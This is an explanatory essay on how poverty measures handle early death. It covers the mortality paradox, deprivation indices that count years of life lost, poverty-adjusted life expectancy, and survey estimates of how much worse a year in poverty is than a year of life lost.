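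They say they used the pollution results for these corrections, but the numbers do not fit. For a state with a poverty rate of 9% and a differential of 1.12, an effect of 9.4% for each 1% would give a corrected rate of about 26%. An effect of 1.6% gives 10.8%, in line with the published corrections. The 1-to-3-point range is therefore a plausible rough size for the bias, but it does not support the 9% estimate. Small corrections can still reverse the order of states with similar rates, so state rankings of old-age poverty are less reliable than they look.

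### Deaths, births and the global trend

In *On the contribution of demographic change to aggregate poverty measures*, Ravallion (2005) estimated that higher death rates among the poor accounted for 10% to 30% of the developing world's trend decline in poverty at $1 a day in the 1990s. If the poverty rate was falling by one percentage point a year, the higher death rates would have contributed 0.1 to 0.3 points of that.

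Poor people also had more children, and Ravallion found that, under plausible assumptions, this raised poverty by more than the deaths lowered it. Together, the two effects slowed the decline in poverty by 10% to 50% of the trend. Correcting only for deaths would therefore make progress in the 1990s look slower than reported, while correcting for both would make it look faster.

A poverty rate should be corrected for deaths but not for births, because children born into poverty are poor, and taking them out would hide people who need help. Adjusting for births is still useful for finding out how much of a change in the rate came from people's incomes rising or falling.

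Decerf (2022), in *Normative Indicators Combining Poverty and Mortality*, points out that any estimate of how deaths affect poverty depends on the imagined alternative. In the Belgian study, the alternative is that everyone lives as long as top earners in Flanders, and in the American study, it is that rich and poor live equally long within each state. Their corrections of about 1 point and 1 to 3 points therefore measure different things. Decerf also surveys indices that add years lost to death to years spent in poverty, which avoids inventing incomes for the dead.

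The direct bias from a sudden epidemic such as Covid-19 is small. If an epidemic kills 2 people in every 1,000 and all of them are poor, a poverty rate of 20% falls to 19.84%. Lifting one person in 600 out of poverty would lower the rate by about as much. The bias becomes large when the poor die at higher rates for decades, as in the old-age figures, or when an epidemic kills a large part of the population.

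### How the dead would have changed the economy

All these methods add the dead without changing anyone else's income. But if the dead had survived, they would have worked, saved and drawn pensions, which would have changed other people's incomes. *Premature mortality and poverty measurement in an OLG economy* (Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere, 2019) examines this objection with an overlapping-generations model, in which workers and pensioners live at the same time.

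Adding the missing people has three effects on wages in this model. More workers share the same machines and buildings, which lowers wages (capital dilution). The added workers are also mostly poor and save less, so the economy builds up less capital per worker. But people who expect to live longer save more for old age, which adds capital and raises wages.

The loss from capital dilution can be modest. If 30% of national income goes to the owners of capital, as the study assumes, adding 10% more workers without any new capital lowers wages by about 2.8%.

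If capital dilution dominates, adding the dead raises poverty measured against a fixed line, because there are more poor people and everyone's wages are lower. If the extra saving dominates, wages rise and poverty could rise or fall. If the line is tied to the median income, poverty can fall even when wages fall, because the line may fall too.

The age at which people die also matters. In the model, the poorest workers do not save, so keeping more of them alive after they retire has no effect on wages, but it spreads the same pension money among more people. The European corrections add people over 60, so changes in pensions are a more serious concern for these corrections than changes in wages.

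Lefèbvre and colleagues applied a version of the model with ten income classes to France from 1820 to 2010. Including the missing people made estimated wages slightly lower and estimated poverty higher. At a line of $1 a day, poverty was about 3 points higher in the early nineteenth century, but the difference was much smaller in the twentieth, when few French people were that poor. With a line at 60% of the median income, the difference for people over 50 exceeded 5 points in some periods.

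These are simulations. Their agreement with French history is weak evidence for the model, because the study chose productivity and skill levels for each period to reproduce the recorded income and poverty figures. The study also assumes that all income classes have the same number of children, although Ravallion found that differences in births had a larger effect than differences in deaths. The French results do show that the economy-wide effects need not cancel the bias.

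The objection is strongest for epidemics that kill many people of working age. Alwyn Young's *The Gift of the Dying* (2005) simulated the future of South Africa under AIDS. Young expected orphans to get less schooling, which would lower later incomes, but also expected women to have fewer children, partly from fear of infection and partly because scarce labour would raise their wages. In the simulation, the fall in births outweighed the loss of schooling, and future consumption per person rose.

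The dispute over this result is largely about how the epidemic affected birth rates. In *HIV/AIDS and Fertility* (2009), the economist Jane Fortson found that it had changed African birth rates very little, including among women without HIV. If she is right, the main source of Young's predicted gain disappears.

AIDS may be an exception to the usual link between poverty and early death. Lefèbvre and colleagues cite research by Cogneau and Grimm, who found that people with more schooling faced a higher risk of infection because they had more sexual partners. Where the better-off die at higher rates, adding the dead back into the count at their past incomes lowers the headcount ratio.

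Even if Young was right about births, consumption per person leaves out the people who died. It could therefore rise in later generations even though the epidemic was a catastrophe for those living through it.

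## Counting years of life lost alongside years of poverty

A statistician can count early death as a separate loss instead of inventing incomes for the dead. The obvious method is to average the poverty rate and the rate of early death, but Baland and colleagues show that this average can rise when one poor person dies and fall when the next one does.

Their example has three societies in which two people are born every year and nobody lives longer than two years. Newborns are never poor, so the societies differ only in what happens to the one-year-olds. Both are poor in society A, one is poor and the other is dead in society B, and both are dead in society C. The death rate is the share of people born in the last two years who have already died.

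| Society | One-year-olds | Poverty rate | Death rate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Poor, poor | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0/4 = 0 | 0.25 |
| B | Poor, dead | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.29 |
| C | Dead, dead | 0/2 = 0 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.25 |

The score gets worse when a poor person dies between A and B, but it recovers when another dies between B and C.

The problem arises because the two rates have different denominators. The death rate divides by the four people born, so each death adds 0.25. The poverty rate divides by the living, so a poor person who dies drops out of both the numerator and the denominator. The first death lowers that rate by 0.17 and the second lowers it by 0.33. Choosing other weights doesn't help much. If the poverty rate's weight is between about 43% and 60%, the first death worsens the score and the second improves it. Above 60%, both deaths improve it. A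 weight below 43% avoids the contradiction in these three societies, but Baland and colleagues point out that any weight between 0 and 1 will produce it for some societies.

The Human Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme used to publish, had the same fault. It combined deprivation, measured as a share of the living, with the chance of dying before 40, measured as a share of births. Baland and colleagues apply a simplified version to an example in which four people are born each year, two of them into lifelong poverty. The index is 0.25 when both of the poor survive early childhood, 0.29 when one dies, and 0.25 again when both die.

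The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the UN now publishes with researchers at Oxford, classes the living members of a household as deprived in one respect if a child there has died. Only deaths before the age of 18 count, according to *A Transparent Index of Well Being Accounting for Mortality* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2023). The index doesn't include the dead child, so a death in a household that already counted as poor lowers the share of people in poverty. The deprivation added for the surviving members can offset this, because the index also reflects how many deprivations poor people have. But a second child's death in the same household adds no deprivation, and neither does an adult's.

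### One denominator for the poor and the dead

Baland and colleagues repair the average by putting the poor and the dead over the same denominator. They choose an age threshold, 50 in most of their work, and treat any death below it as premature. Their first measure is the Inherited Deprivation index:

ID = (poor + dead/theta) / (living + dead)

"Dead" here means people who died early and would still be under the threshold if they had lived. Theta is the loss from one poverty-year as a fraction of the loss from one year of life lost, so at a theta of 0.5 a lost year is twice as bad as a year in poverty. (The 2021 paper uses the inverse, gamma.)

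In each of the three societies, the reference population is four people, two of whom are either poor or dead. When theta is 1, the index is 0.5 in all three. When theta is 0.5, the index is 0.5 in A, 0.75 in B and 1 in C. Each death now changes the index by the same amount, and a death of this kind improves it only if theta is above 1.

Baland and colleagues prove that this is the only way to rank populations, apart from the choice of theta, that obeys seven rules. Four of the rules do most of the work:

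- A dead person who would by now have passed the age threshold makes no difference.
- Being alive and not poor is better than being poor, and better than being prematurely dead.
- Within the reference population, only a person's status matters, not the year of their birth.
- If deprivation falls in one group and stays the same in the rest of the population, it falls overall, provided the size of the reference population doesn't change.

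The other three rules are that names don't matter, that doubling the population leaves the index unchanged (replication invariance), and that adding one person to a large enough population can't overturn a ranking. The average of two rates breaks the fourth rule. A group can be a single person, so if a poor person's death counts as a loss in one society, it has to count as a loss in every society.

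Dropping dead people from the reference population once they would have reached the age threshold avoids counting everyone who has ever died, but it brings back part of the mortality paradox. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the person on 2 dies in the ten-person population, where three people are poor. If they were 30, they stay in the reference population, and the index remains at 30% with a theta of 1 or rises to 40% with a theta of 0.5. If they were 60, they drop out, and the index falls to 22.2%, as the headcount ratio does. Even the 30-year-old drops out after 20 years, when they would have turned 50, though a living poor person of 50 still counts. The median age at death in Baland and colleagues' data is 64, so a threshold of 50 excludes more than half of all deaths immediately. The only remedy is to raise the threshold, which means counting more deaths as premature.

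### What the dead would have earned

Unlike corrections that assign incomes to the dead, the index ignores how they would have lived. Baland and colleagues defend this with an example of a population that is half men and half women, all poor. Women who survive to the next period will escape poverty, and men who survive will not. If all the women die, every survivor is poor, and the index is 1 when theta is 1. If all the men die, no survivor is poor, and the index is 0.5 for the same theta. Counting the dead at the incomes they would have had gives a poverty rate of 50% in both cases. Baland and colleagues consider this wrong, because equal numbers die but more of the survivors are poor in the first case.

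That seems right as a description of the two outcomes, but it is an uncomfortable guide for an agency that can save only one of the groups, because the agency scores better by saving the people with better prospects. At a theta of 1, it gets no credit for saving someone who will stay poor, the same bias that the headcount ratio had when the dead were given a welfare-neutral income. At a theta of 0.5, it gets half as much credit for saving that person as for saving someone who will not be poor.

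### When the loss is recorded

Inherited Deprivation is a backward-looking index. Rwanda's figure still includes children who died in the 1994 genocide, so it may be a fair account of what the country has lost, but it is little use for judging its present government. The index also needs decades of death records for a territory whose borders haven't moved. Baland and colleagues found that France's figure dropped abruptly in 1919, when Alsace-Lorraine returned from Germany. The region's living people joined the French population, but those who had died there since 1870 were in German records, so the index left them out even though it is designed to keep counting the dead.

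The second measure, Generated Deprivation, uses only the deaths of the current year and charges all the lost years to that year:

years lost = sum over ages a below the threshold of deaths at age a × (threshold − a − 1)

GD = (poor + years lost/theta) / (living + years lost)

With a threshold of 50, a person who dies at 40 adds 9 lost years rather than 10, because people in this model die at the end of the year.

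To compare the two measures, Baland and colleagues imagine a population in which one person is born each year, everyone lives for three years and nobody is poor. The threshold is three years and theta is 1. At the end of year 0, a disaster kills all three people alive. The newborn loses two years of life, the one-year-old loses one, and the two-year-old loses none, since they would have died then anyway. Death rates then return to normal.

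| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Inherited Deprivation | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Generated Deprivation | 3/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both measures record three lost years. Inherited Deprivation records them in the years when the missing people would have been alive, two in year 1 and one in year 2. Generated Deprivation records all three in the year of the disaster and then returns to zero.

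The same pattern appears in real data from Haiti's 2010 earthquake, which killed about 315,000 people according to the Global Burden of Disease database. Because their data ended in 2015, Baland and colleagues had to set the threshold at five years, so the series covers only the deaths of small children. The part of Generated Deprivation that comes from early death jumps in 2010 and returns to trend a year later. The same part of Inherited Deprivation jumps less and stays above trend for four more years.

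In a stationary population, where births, death rates and poverty stay constant, the two measures are equal. Baland and colleagues make this one of three rules that together single out Generated Deprivation. The second is that people who died before the current year don't affect the index. The third is that a country's figure must be a weighted average of the figures for its subgroups, such as men and women. Under these rules, the index can still perversely fall when more people die, because lost years also enlarge the denominator. This can happen when the weight on a lost year, 1/theta, is smaller than the headcount ratio. A theta of 1 or less prevents it in every population.

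Generated Deprivation also depends on the number of births, which the missing-poor corrections kept separate from deaths. Suppose a country of 1,000 people, none of them poor, has 40 births a year and an infant death rate of 5%. Two infants die, 98 years of life are lost, and the index is 8.9% at a theta of 1. With only 20 births, one infant would have died, 49 years would have been lost, and the index would have been 4.8%, even though each baby's chance of survival was the same. Anyone comparing the index between two years should therefore check whether births fell.

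### Poverty and early death since 1990

Baland and colleagues calculated Generated Deprivation for 113 low- and middle-income countries, with a poverty line of $1.90 a day, a threshold of 50 and a theta of 1. For 2015, they report 705 million poverty-years in their introduction and 703 million in the detailed calculation. People who died early that year lost another 402 million years of life.

| | 1990 | 2015 |
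|---|---|---|
| People alive (millions) | 4,200 | 6,010 |
| Poverty-years (millions) | 1,886 | 703 |
| Years of life lost (millions) | 701 | 402 |
| Generated Deprivation | 52.8% | 17.2% |
| Lost years as a share of the total | 27% | 36% |

Poverty and years of life lost both fell a great deal, and poverty fell faster. Children aged five or under accounted for close to 70% of the years of life lost in 2015, partly because each death in infancy counts as almost 50 lost years.

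From the last row, Baland and colleagues conclude that leaving out early death understates deprivation by at least 36%. They say "at least" because a theta below 1 or a higher threshold would raise the share, and a threshold of 80 raises it above 60%. But a poverty line high enough to double the number of poor people would lower the share to 22%, so 36% is a minimum only for extreme poverty at $1.90 a day. The World Bank has since moved to a higher line.

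In most countries, the poverty rate and Generated Deprivation move in the same direction. Baland and colleagues compared every country with itself five years earlier and found opposite trends in 8.4% of cases. That figure rises to 26.9% as theta approaches zero and only deaths matter. In the Comoros, the poverty rate rose by 60% between 1990 and 2015 while Generated Deprivation fell by 23%, because far fewer people were dying young. In Botswana, the poverty rate fell by 12% between 1990 and 2001, but Generated Deprivation hardly changed.

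Generated Deprivation differs from the poverty rate more in level than in trend. In 1993, Gabon and Morocco had nearly the same poverty rate, at 5.2% and 5.8%, but life expectancy was 59 years in Gabon and 67 in Morocco. Morocco's Generated Deprivation was 15.7%. The published figure for Gabon is 17.9%, though the populations and lost years published with it give 18.7%. Azerbaijan, where extreme poverty had almost disappeared, drops 26 places in the 2010 and 2014 rankings when early deaths are counted.

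### Poverty-adjusted life expectancy

A percentage that mixes poor people with lost years is hard to picture. The same three economists have since proposed an index measured in years, poverty-adjusted life expectancy (PALE). They derive it from a 1953 idea of the economist John Harsanyi, who suggested judging a society by the lifetime welfare a person would expect there if they didn't know whose life they would get.

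Baland and colleagues apply this to a newborn. Let u(NP) be the welfare from a year lived out of poverty, u(P) the welfare from a year lived in poverty, and zero the welfare from a year dead. The newborn survives to age a with probability V(a), and a survivor of that age is poor with probability p(a). If a year counts the same at every age, and income matters only by making someone poor or not poor, expected lifetime welfare is

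EU = sum over all ages of V(a) × [(1 − p(a)) × u(NP) + p(a) × u(P)]

Suppose also that the chance of being poor is the same at every age and equal to the headcount ratio, H. The survival probabilities add up to life expectancy at birth, LE, so the sum simplifies to

EU = LE × [u(NP) − H × (u(NP) − u(P))]

Dividing by u(NP) converts welfare into years:

PALE = LE × (1 − theta × H), where theta = (u(NP) − u(P)) / u(NP)

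Theta is now the share of a year's welfare that a person loses by being poor. With a life expectancy of 70 and a headcount ratio of 20%, PALE is 70 years at a theta of 0, 63 at a theta of 0.5 and 56 at a theta of 1, which is the number of years a newborn could expect to spend out of poverty.

The assumption that poverty is equally likely at every age is a bad one wherever the poor die young, because fewer poor people reach the later ages. Baland and colleagues show that they can drop this assumption if the population is stationary. An example from their slides, *Integrating mortality into poverty measurement through the Poverty-Adjusted Life Expectancy* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2025), illustrates why. In each of two societies, one person is born every year into a poor family and one into a non-poor family. The non-poor live for four years. The poor live for one year in the first society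 and for three in the second.

| | Poor live one year | Poor live three years |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount ratio | 1/5 = 20% | 3/7 = 43% |
| Life expectancy | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Years in poverty per newborn | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| PALE at theta 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| PALE at theta 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.75 |

In the first society, half of all newborns will live one year, in poverty, so the average newborn can expect half a year in poverty. Multiplying the headcount ratio (20%) by life expectancy (2.5 years) gives the same answer, even though the poor die much earlier. This works because the people alive at one moment in a stationary population represent all the years that one generation will live.

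The headcount ratio makes the first society look much better, though the only difference is that its poor people die two years sooner. PALE ranks the second society higher at any theta below 1. Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2022), in *Integrating Mortality into Poverty Measurement through the Poverty Adjusted Life Expectancy Index*, call PALE the first poverty index that always puts a positive value on lifespan and avoids the mortality paradox. But the table shows that at a theta of 1, PALE gives no value to the two extra years of life, because the people who gain them spend them in poverty.

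The other limit is that real populations are not stationary. Baland and colleagues answer that life expectancy has the same weakness, since it applies this year's death rates to an imaginary newborn's whole life, yet people accept it as a summary of this year's mortality without taking it for a forecast. The comparison is fair, but PALE has a further problem because it combines a life expectancy based on this year's deaths with a headcount ratio that covers only people who survived earlier years. After a one-off wave of deaths among the poor, the index can therefore settle above its starting point.

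Health researchers had already proposed the version with a theta of 1 in 2018, under the name poverty-free life expectancy. Across 90 countries, women could expect an average of 66 poverty-free years out of a life expectancy of 76.3, and men 61.6 out of 71.0, according to a summary of their results by IISD, a research institute that follows the UN's development goals.

### What PALE leaves out

PALE uses the headcount ratio, so Sen's complaint that the ratio ignores the depth of poverty applies to it too. PALE also gives the same score to two countries with the same life expectancy and headcount ratio, even if poverty and early death affect the same families in one and different families in the other. Baland and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that detecting the difference would take data on mortality by income and on how people move in and out of poverty, which most poor countries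 lack.

PALE also gives an extra year to an 85-year-old the same value as an extra year to a child. For anyone who thinks early deaths are worse, Baland and colleagues offer a variant, the expected deprivation index:

ED = (years lost before the threshold + theta × LE × H) / (LE + years lost before the threshold)

The years lost are those a newborn can expect to lose by dying before the threshold age, at this year's death rates. If the threshold is higher than anyone's lifespan, this index ranks countries as PALE does. With a threshold of 50 and a theta of 1, the index for low- and middle-income countries fell from 50% in 1990 to 15% in 2019. Unlike Generated Deprivation, this index is based on a newborn's chances, so the number of births doesn't affect the part that measures early death. Its drawback is that a national figure is no longer an average of the figures for separate groups.

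### Comparisons that hold at every theta

In Botswana, poverty and life expectancy both fell between 1990 and 2000. At a theta of 1, which gives poverty the most weight it can have without counting as worse than death, PALE fell from 42 years to 32. At a theta of 0, PALE equals life expectancy, which fell by 18 years. Baland and colleagues conclude that welfare in Botswana unambiguously declined.

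PALE gives a much clearer result than Generated Deprivation, which stayed roughly flat. A likely reason is that AIDS killed many adults in their thirties and forties. With a threshold of 50, Generated Deprivation counts only 9 lost years for a death at 40, but PALE has no threshold and counts all the years the person could have expected to live.

Pakistan and Bangladesh in 2021 are a less obvious case, because each country does better on one of the two indicators.

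| 2021 | Pakistan | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 64.0 | 71.4 |
| Headcount ratio | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Expected years out of poverty | 61.3 | 67.2 |
| Expected years in poverty | 2.7 | 4.3 |

Compared with a newborn in Pakistan, one in Bangladesh can expect nearly six more years out of poverty and fewer than two extra years in it. Bangladesh therefore ranks higher if a year in poverty is no worse than a year lost to death. To rank Pakistan higher, someone would have to think a year in poverty several times as bad as a year lost to death.

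A country ranks above another for every theta from 0 to 1 if it has both the longer life expectancy and more expected years out of poverty. These are the values of PALE at theta = 0 and theta = 1. Because PALE equals LE − theta × LE × H, which is a straight line in theta, a country that scores higher at both ends also scores higher everywhere between them.

When two countries rank differently at a theta of 0 than at a theta of 1, their ranking depends on the theta chosen. Suppose one country has a life expectancy of 60 and a headcount ratio of 5%, and another has 62 and 15%. The second is ahead by two years at a theta of 0 and behind by 4.3 years at a theta of 1. The two are level at a theta of about 0.32, so someone who thinks a person loses more than a third of a year's welfare by spending that year in poverty should prefer the first country.

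Theta affects the explanation of a change even where everyone agrees on its direction. The World Bank's *Exploring a new measure of human development* reports that life expectancy in low- and middle-income countries rose from 62.3 years in 1990 to 71.1 in 2019, while PALE at a theta of 1 rose from 34.4 to 64.2. Of that gain of almost 30 years, 21 come from a fall in the expected time spent in extreme poverty. At a theta of 0, the gain consists entirely of the 8.8 extra years of life expectancy.

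The poverty line has as large an effect. In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025) measure worldwide progress against a line that is higher in richer countries. By that standard, 54% of the world was poor in 1980 and 24% in 2023, while life expectancy rose from 63 to 73. With a theta of 1, PALE was about 55 years in 2023, well below the 64 years that developing countries alone had reached in 2019 under the extreme poverty line. With a theta of 0.5, Decerf and colleagues attribute 54% of the improvement from 1980 to 2020 to lower poverty and 46% to lower mortality. A PALE figure is therefore almost impossible to interpret without its poverty line and theta.

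Cases like Pakistan and Bangladesh are fairly common, but they are a minority of the hard ones. The World Bank account compares every pair of countries in each year from 1990 to 2019. Poverty and life expectancy point in opposite directions in 23% of the comparisons, and PALE settles 37% of these conflicts without requiring a choice of theta. When each country is compared with itself five years earlier, the two indicators conflict in 27% of cases, and PALE settles 38% of them. The remaining conflicts depend on how bad a year in poverty is compared with a year of life lost.

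## Weighing a year in poverty against a year of life lost

Anyone who adds years in poverty to years of life lost has to choose theta, the number that sets how bad one is compared with the other. If a year out of poverty is worth 1 and a year of being dead is worth 0, a year in poverty is worth 1 − theta. Suppose someone who would have stayed poor dies a year earlier than they otherwise would. In an index such as PALE, the effect on total welfare depends on theta:

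| Theta | Value of a year in poverty | Poverty-years as bad as one lost year | Effect of the earlier death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No number is enough | Loss of 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Loss of 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.33 | Loss of 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No change |
| 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.8 | Gain of 0.25 |

Above 1, the mortality paradox returns, because the index improves when a poor person dies.

### Why theta should stay below 1

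Baland and colleagues defend a ceiling of 1 partly by revealed preference, inferring what people want from what they do. Nearly all poor people choose not to end their lives, so they presumably prefer poverty to death. Baland and colleagues acknowledge research linking poverty to mental illnesses that lead to suicide, but they consider the ceiling reasonable as long as very few young people would rather be dead than poor.

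This argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who stays alive is judging their whole future, while theta concerns a single year. A person who expects to escape poverty may put up with several years they consider worse than nothing. Others stay alive for their children's sake or because they are afraid of dying. Small children, who account for most of the years of life lost in poor countries, make no such choice.

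The other argument is about policy. With theta above 1, a programme that only delays a poor person's death by a year increases total deprivation, a judgement that Baland and colleagues call "arguably dubious". Decerf and colleagues accept that some destitute people might be worse off than dead, but say that governments can hardly design policies on the assumption that a poor person's death is an improvement. This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on how good poor people's lives are. Someone may decide that their own life is not worth continuing, but an agency that earned credit for their death would have a reason to withhold food and medicine.

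The hardest cases are lives of extreme suffering, such as a homeless person dying in pain without treatment. Baland and colleagues reply that such cases are too few to affect a national figure. They don't have to be very rare for theta to stay below 1, because theta describes the average year in poverty. If one such year in ten is worth −1 and the others are worth 0.4, the average is 0.26 and theta is 0.74. The index then improves when the worst lives are prolonged, which may be a mistake. Raising theta above 1 would be a bigger mistake, because it would count the other nine years as worse than years of life lost. A better remedy is to measure severe suffering separately, so that relieving someone's pain improves the score even if they remain poor.

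Health economists set no such ceiling. Their standard unit, the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), counts a year in full health as 1 and being dead as 0. Most states of poor health fall in between, but some have negative values. As *The QALY is ableist* points out, extending the life of a person in one of these states produces negative QALYs, just as extending a poor person's life would lower PALE if theta were above 1.

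A theta of exactly 1 is also too high for an agency that acts on the index, since saving any money at all would justify letting a poor person die.

### Asking people what they would give up

The ceiling still allows any value of theta from 0 to 1. Decerf and colleagues made the first direct estimates of theta in a December 2025 working paper, revised in March 2026. They surveyed nearly 20,000 people online in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

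Respondents imagined having a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug would give them between 1 and 40 extra years, but it would cost so much that they would spend the rest of their lives in poverty, including the years they would have had anyway. The survey stated the poverty line in local currency ($16,800 per person per year for Americans).

Someone with D years left and an offer of N more is choosing between D years at their current standard of living and D + N years in poverty. If they value future years as much as the present one, they should take the drug when

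(D + N) × (1 − theta) > D, or theta < N/(D + N)

A person who accepts 15 years in poverty instead of 10 years at their current standard therefore has a theta below 1/3, and a person who refuses has a theta of at least 1/3. Each respondent made only three such choices, too few to determine an individual's theta precisely. Decerf and colleagues varied D and N at random and used the share of people accepting each offer to estimate how theta varies across the population.

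In another version of the question, the drug costs half the respondent's household income. People can picture this more easily, but half of a typical income usually leaves a household above the poverty line. Decerf and colleagues therefore used only the answers of people who said they would become poor if their income fell to half or a quarter of its current level. They treat the results as minimums for theta. People who would become poor at half their income probably earn less than the typical non-poor person, so they have less to lose. For those who would become poor at a quarter of their income, Decerf and colleagues counted the loss as two successive halvings and cautiously assumed that the second hurts no more than the first.

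| Estimates of theta, without discounting future years | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cost is poverty, all countries | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Cost is poverty, Nigeria (lowest) | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Cost is poverty, Colombia (highest) | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Cost is half of income, poor at a half (minimum) | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Cost is half of income, poor at a quarter (minimum) | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Discounting future years by 3% a year lowers the estimates slightly, to 0.51 for Nigeria. Decerf and colleagues conclude that theta plausibly lies between 0.5 and 1. They suggest 0.5 as a cautious choice and 0.75, the middle of the range, as a benchmark. At 0.75, losing one year of life is as bad as spending 1.33 years in poverty.

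The results were similar with or without the people who accepted the drug for a small gain but refused it for a larger one. In the first five countries surveyed, about a third of respondents saw photographs of poor and better-off homes, which hardly affected their choices. Decerf and colleagues also asked Americans, Colombians and Indonesians what other people in their country would choose. Two thirds thought others would rather live to 50 free of poverty than to 75 in poverty, which again implies a theta above 1/3.

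### How far to trust the answers

Few respondents seem to hold a view close to the average. When the offer improved enough to raise the threshold from 1/3 to 2/3, the share willing to accept poverty rose by only about 10 percentage points, which suggests that only about one in ten respondents has a theta between those values. Many of the others refused poverty on almost any terms. In the second round of the survey, fewer than half would accept 44 years in poverty instead of 4 years at their current standard of living.

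That offer tests a theta of 0.91, the highest value below 1 that any question could test. The median of 0.95 therefore depends on how the researchers filled the gap between 0.91 and 1. They also assigned a theta of exactly 1 to people who never took the drug and said that life in poverty was not worth living, although some of these people may consider it worse than death. Because the researchers assumed the ceiling of 1, the survey's results can't be evidence for it.

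Most respondents were imagining a condition they had never lived in. *Better the devil you know* reports that when 4,000 people in Britain and America chose between happiness and physical health, unhappy people were more likely to choose unhappy lives and unhealthy people unhealthy ones. Similarly, according to *Preference-based measures of health-related quality of life in congenital mobility impairment*, people born with a disability adapt to it better than people who acquire one later. If the same is true of poverty, asking people who are not poor will tend to produce too high a theta for those who have always been poor.

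The survey can't settle this, because it reached few of the world's poorest people. The researchers planned to survey ten countries, including low-income ones, according to the plan they filed in the AEA RCT Registry, *Survey-based values for the trade-off between poverty and longevity* (2024). The paper covers seven, all middle- or high-income. In Nigeria, 73% of respondents had been to university, compared with 9% of the population. Weighting the answers to match national education levels made little difference, but it can't show how people without internet access would have answered.

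People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *Moral preferences over health-wealth trade-offs*, Filippin and Mantovani (2025) asked people in Italy, Britain and the United States to choose between deaths and job losses in the pandemic, and found that their choices depended mostly on health outcomes. The two results don't contradict each other, because losing a job is different from lifelong poverty. But people may be more willing to give up years of their own lives than to accept other people's deaths.

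Theta also depends on the poverty line. The American respondents pictured life on about $46 a day, while the World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3. Life below a lower line is harder, so theta should normally be higher. In the survey, however, Nigeria had both the lowest line and the lowest theta, perhaps because people who live closer to poverty fear it less. Until someone repeats the survey with the extreme poverty line, there is little basis for applying 0.75 to figures on extreme poverty.

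### The value of a statistical life

Economists more often compare lives with money, using the value of a statistical life. This is the total that people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $10 million.

Decerf and colleagues prefer to count years in poverty because many people object to putting a price on life. They add that analyses using the value of a statistical life usually add up the money lost regardless of whether rich or poor people lose it. But counting poverty-years leaves out any loss of income that doesn't push someone below the poverty line.

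Decerf and colleagues also calculated theta from the value of a statistical life, taking $5 million to $15 million as the plausible range for the United States. They had to assume how quickly welfare falls as income falls, because a $100 payment is a small loss and poverty is a large one. Their estimates run from 0.03 to 0.94, a range they consider too wide to be useful.

The estimates are less evenly spread than that range suggests, since only 2 of the 36 combinations of assumptions they tried give a theta above 0.5, and none does at $10 million. American respondents to the drug question, by contrast, had a mean theta of 0.70 to 0.74. The gap is large, since a theta of 0.1 would make one lost year as bad as ten years in poverty. Either method could be wrong. Extrapolating from a $100 payment to a life in poverty requires a guess about welfare at incomes far below those of most people who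 make such payments, and the survey respondents were guessing too. Still, 0.5 is not a safe minimum for theta when the standard method mostly gives lower values.

### Three uses of the estimates

Some of Decerf and colleagues' conclusions depend heavily on that minimum. For example, they credit lower poverty with 54% of the world's progress since 1980, assuming a theta of 0.5. In the most recent years, its share is more than two thirds. With the benchmark theta of 0.75, their poverty and life expectancy figures imply that PALE rose from about 37 years in 1980 to about 60 in 2023. With a theta of 0.1, it would have risen only from about 60 to 71, mostly because people were living longer.

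For Covid-19, they compare the extra years people spent in poverty with the years of life lost in 2020 and 2021. Dividing the years of life lost by the extra years in poverty gives the value of theta at which the two losses are equal. If theta is higher than this, poverty was the greater loss.

| Per 100 people | Extra poverty-years | Years of life lost | Theta at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
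| World | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.44 |
| Low-income countries | 5.3 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| Lower-middle-income | 9.4 | 2.6 | 0.28 |
| Upper-middle-income | 1.6 | 1.8 | Above 1 |
| High-income | −1.2 | 2.1 | None |

In the two richer groups, deaths caused a greater loss than poverty at any theta up to 1. Poverty fell in the high-income group, where some governments had expanded social protection. In the two poorer groups, poverty caused the greater loss at any theta above 0.28. The worldwide result is less certain, because 0.44 is close to the bottom of the survey's range.

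The energy example concerns governments that keep fuel cheap. Ending these subsidies everywhere would reduce air pollution and save about 25 million years of life a year. Decerf and colleagues estimate that it would also add 150 million poverty-years if governments gave households no compensation. If compensation prevents a share s of the added poverty, the net effect in millions of years is

25 − theta × 150 × (1 − s)

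At a theta of 0.5, governments would have to prevent two thirds of the added poverty to break even. At 0.75 they would have to prevent 78%, and at 0.05 none. The calculation covers only the short term and leaves out the benefits of slowing climate change.

The figure of 150 million also looks too high. It comes from an estimate that higher energy prices would increase the number of poor people by 3% to 4%. By the paper's poverty standard, about 1.9 billion people are poor, and 4% of that is less than 80 million. If the increase is 78 million, governments would have to prevent about 36% of the added poverty at a theta of 0.5 and 57% at 0.75. Here, correcting the poverty estimate changes the answer more than switching between the two suggested values of theta.

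### When poor people's lives count for less

In these three examples, theta compares total years in poverty with total years of life. An official could also use it to decide whom to save, with results that are hard to defend. Suppose a hospital can give one patient ten more years. At a theta of 0.75, those years count as 10 if the patient is not poor, but only 2.5 if the patient is poor and will stay poor. Saving one non-poor patient therefore counts as much as saving four poor ones. At the survey's median of 0.95, it counts as much as saving 20. Theta is higher when people believe poverty is worse, and a higher theta gives the hospital less credit for keeping poor patients alive.

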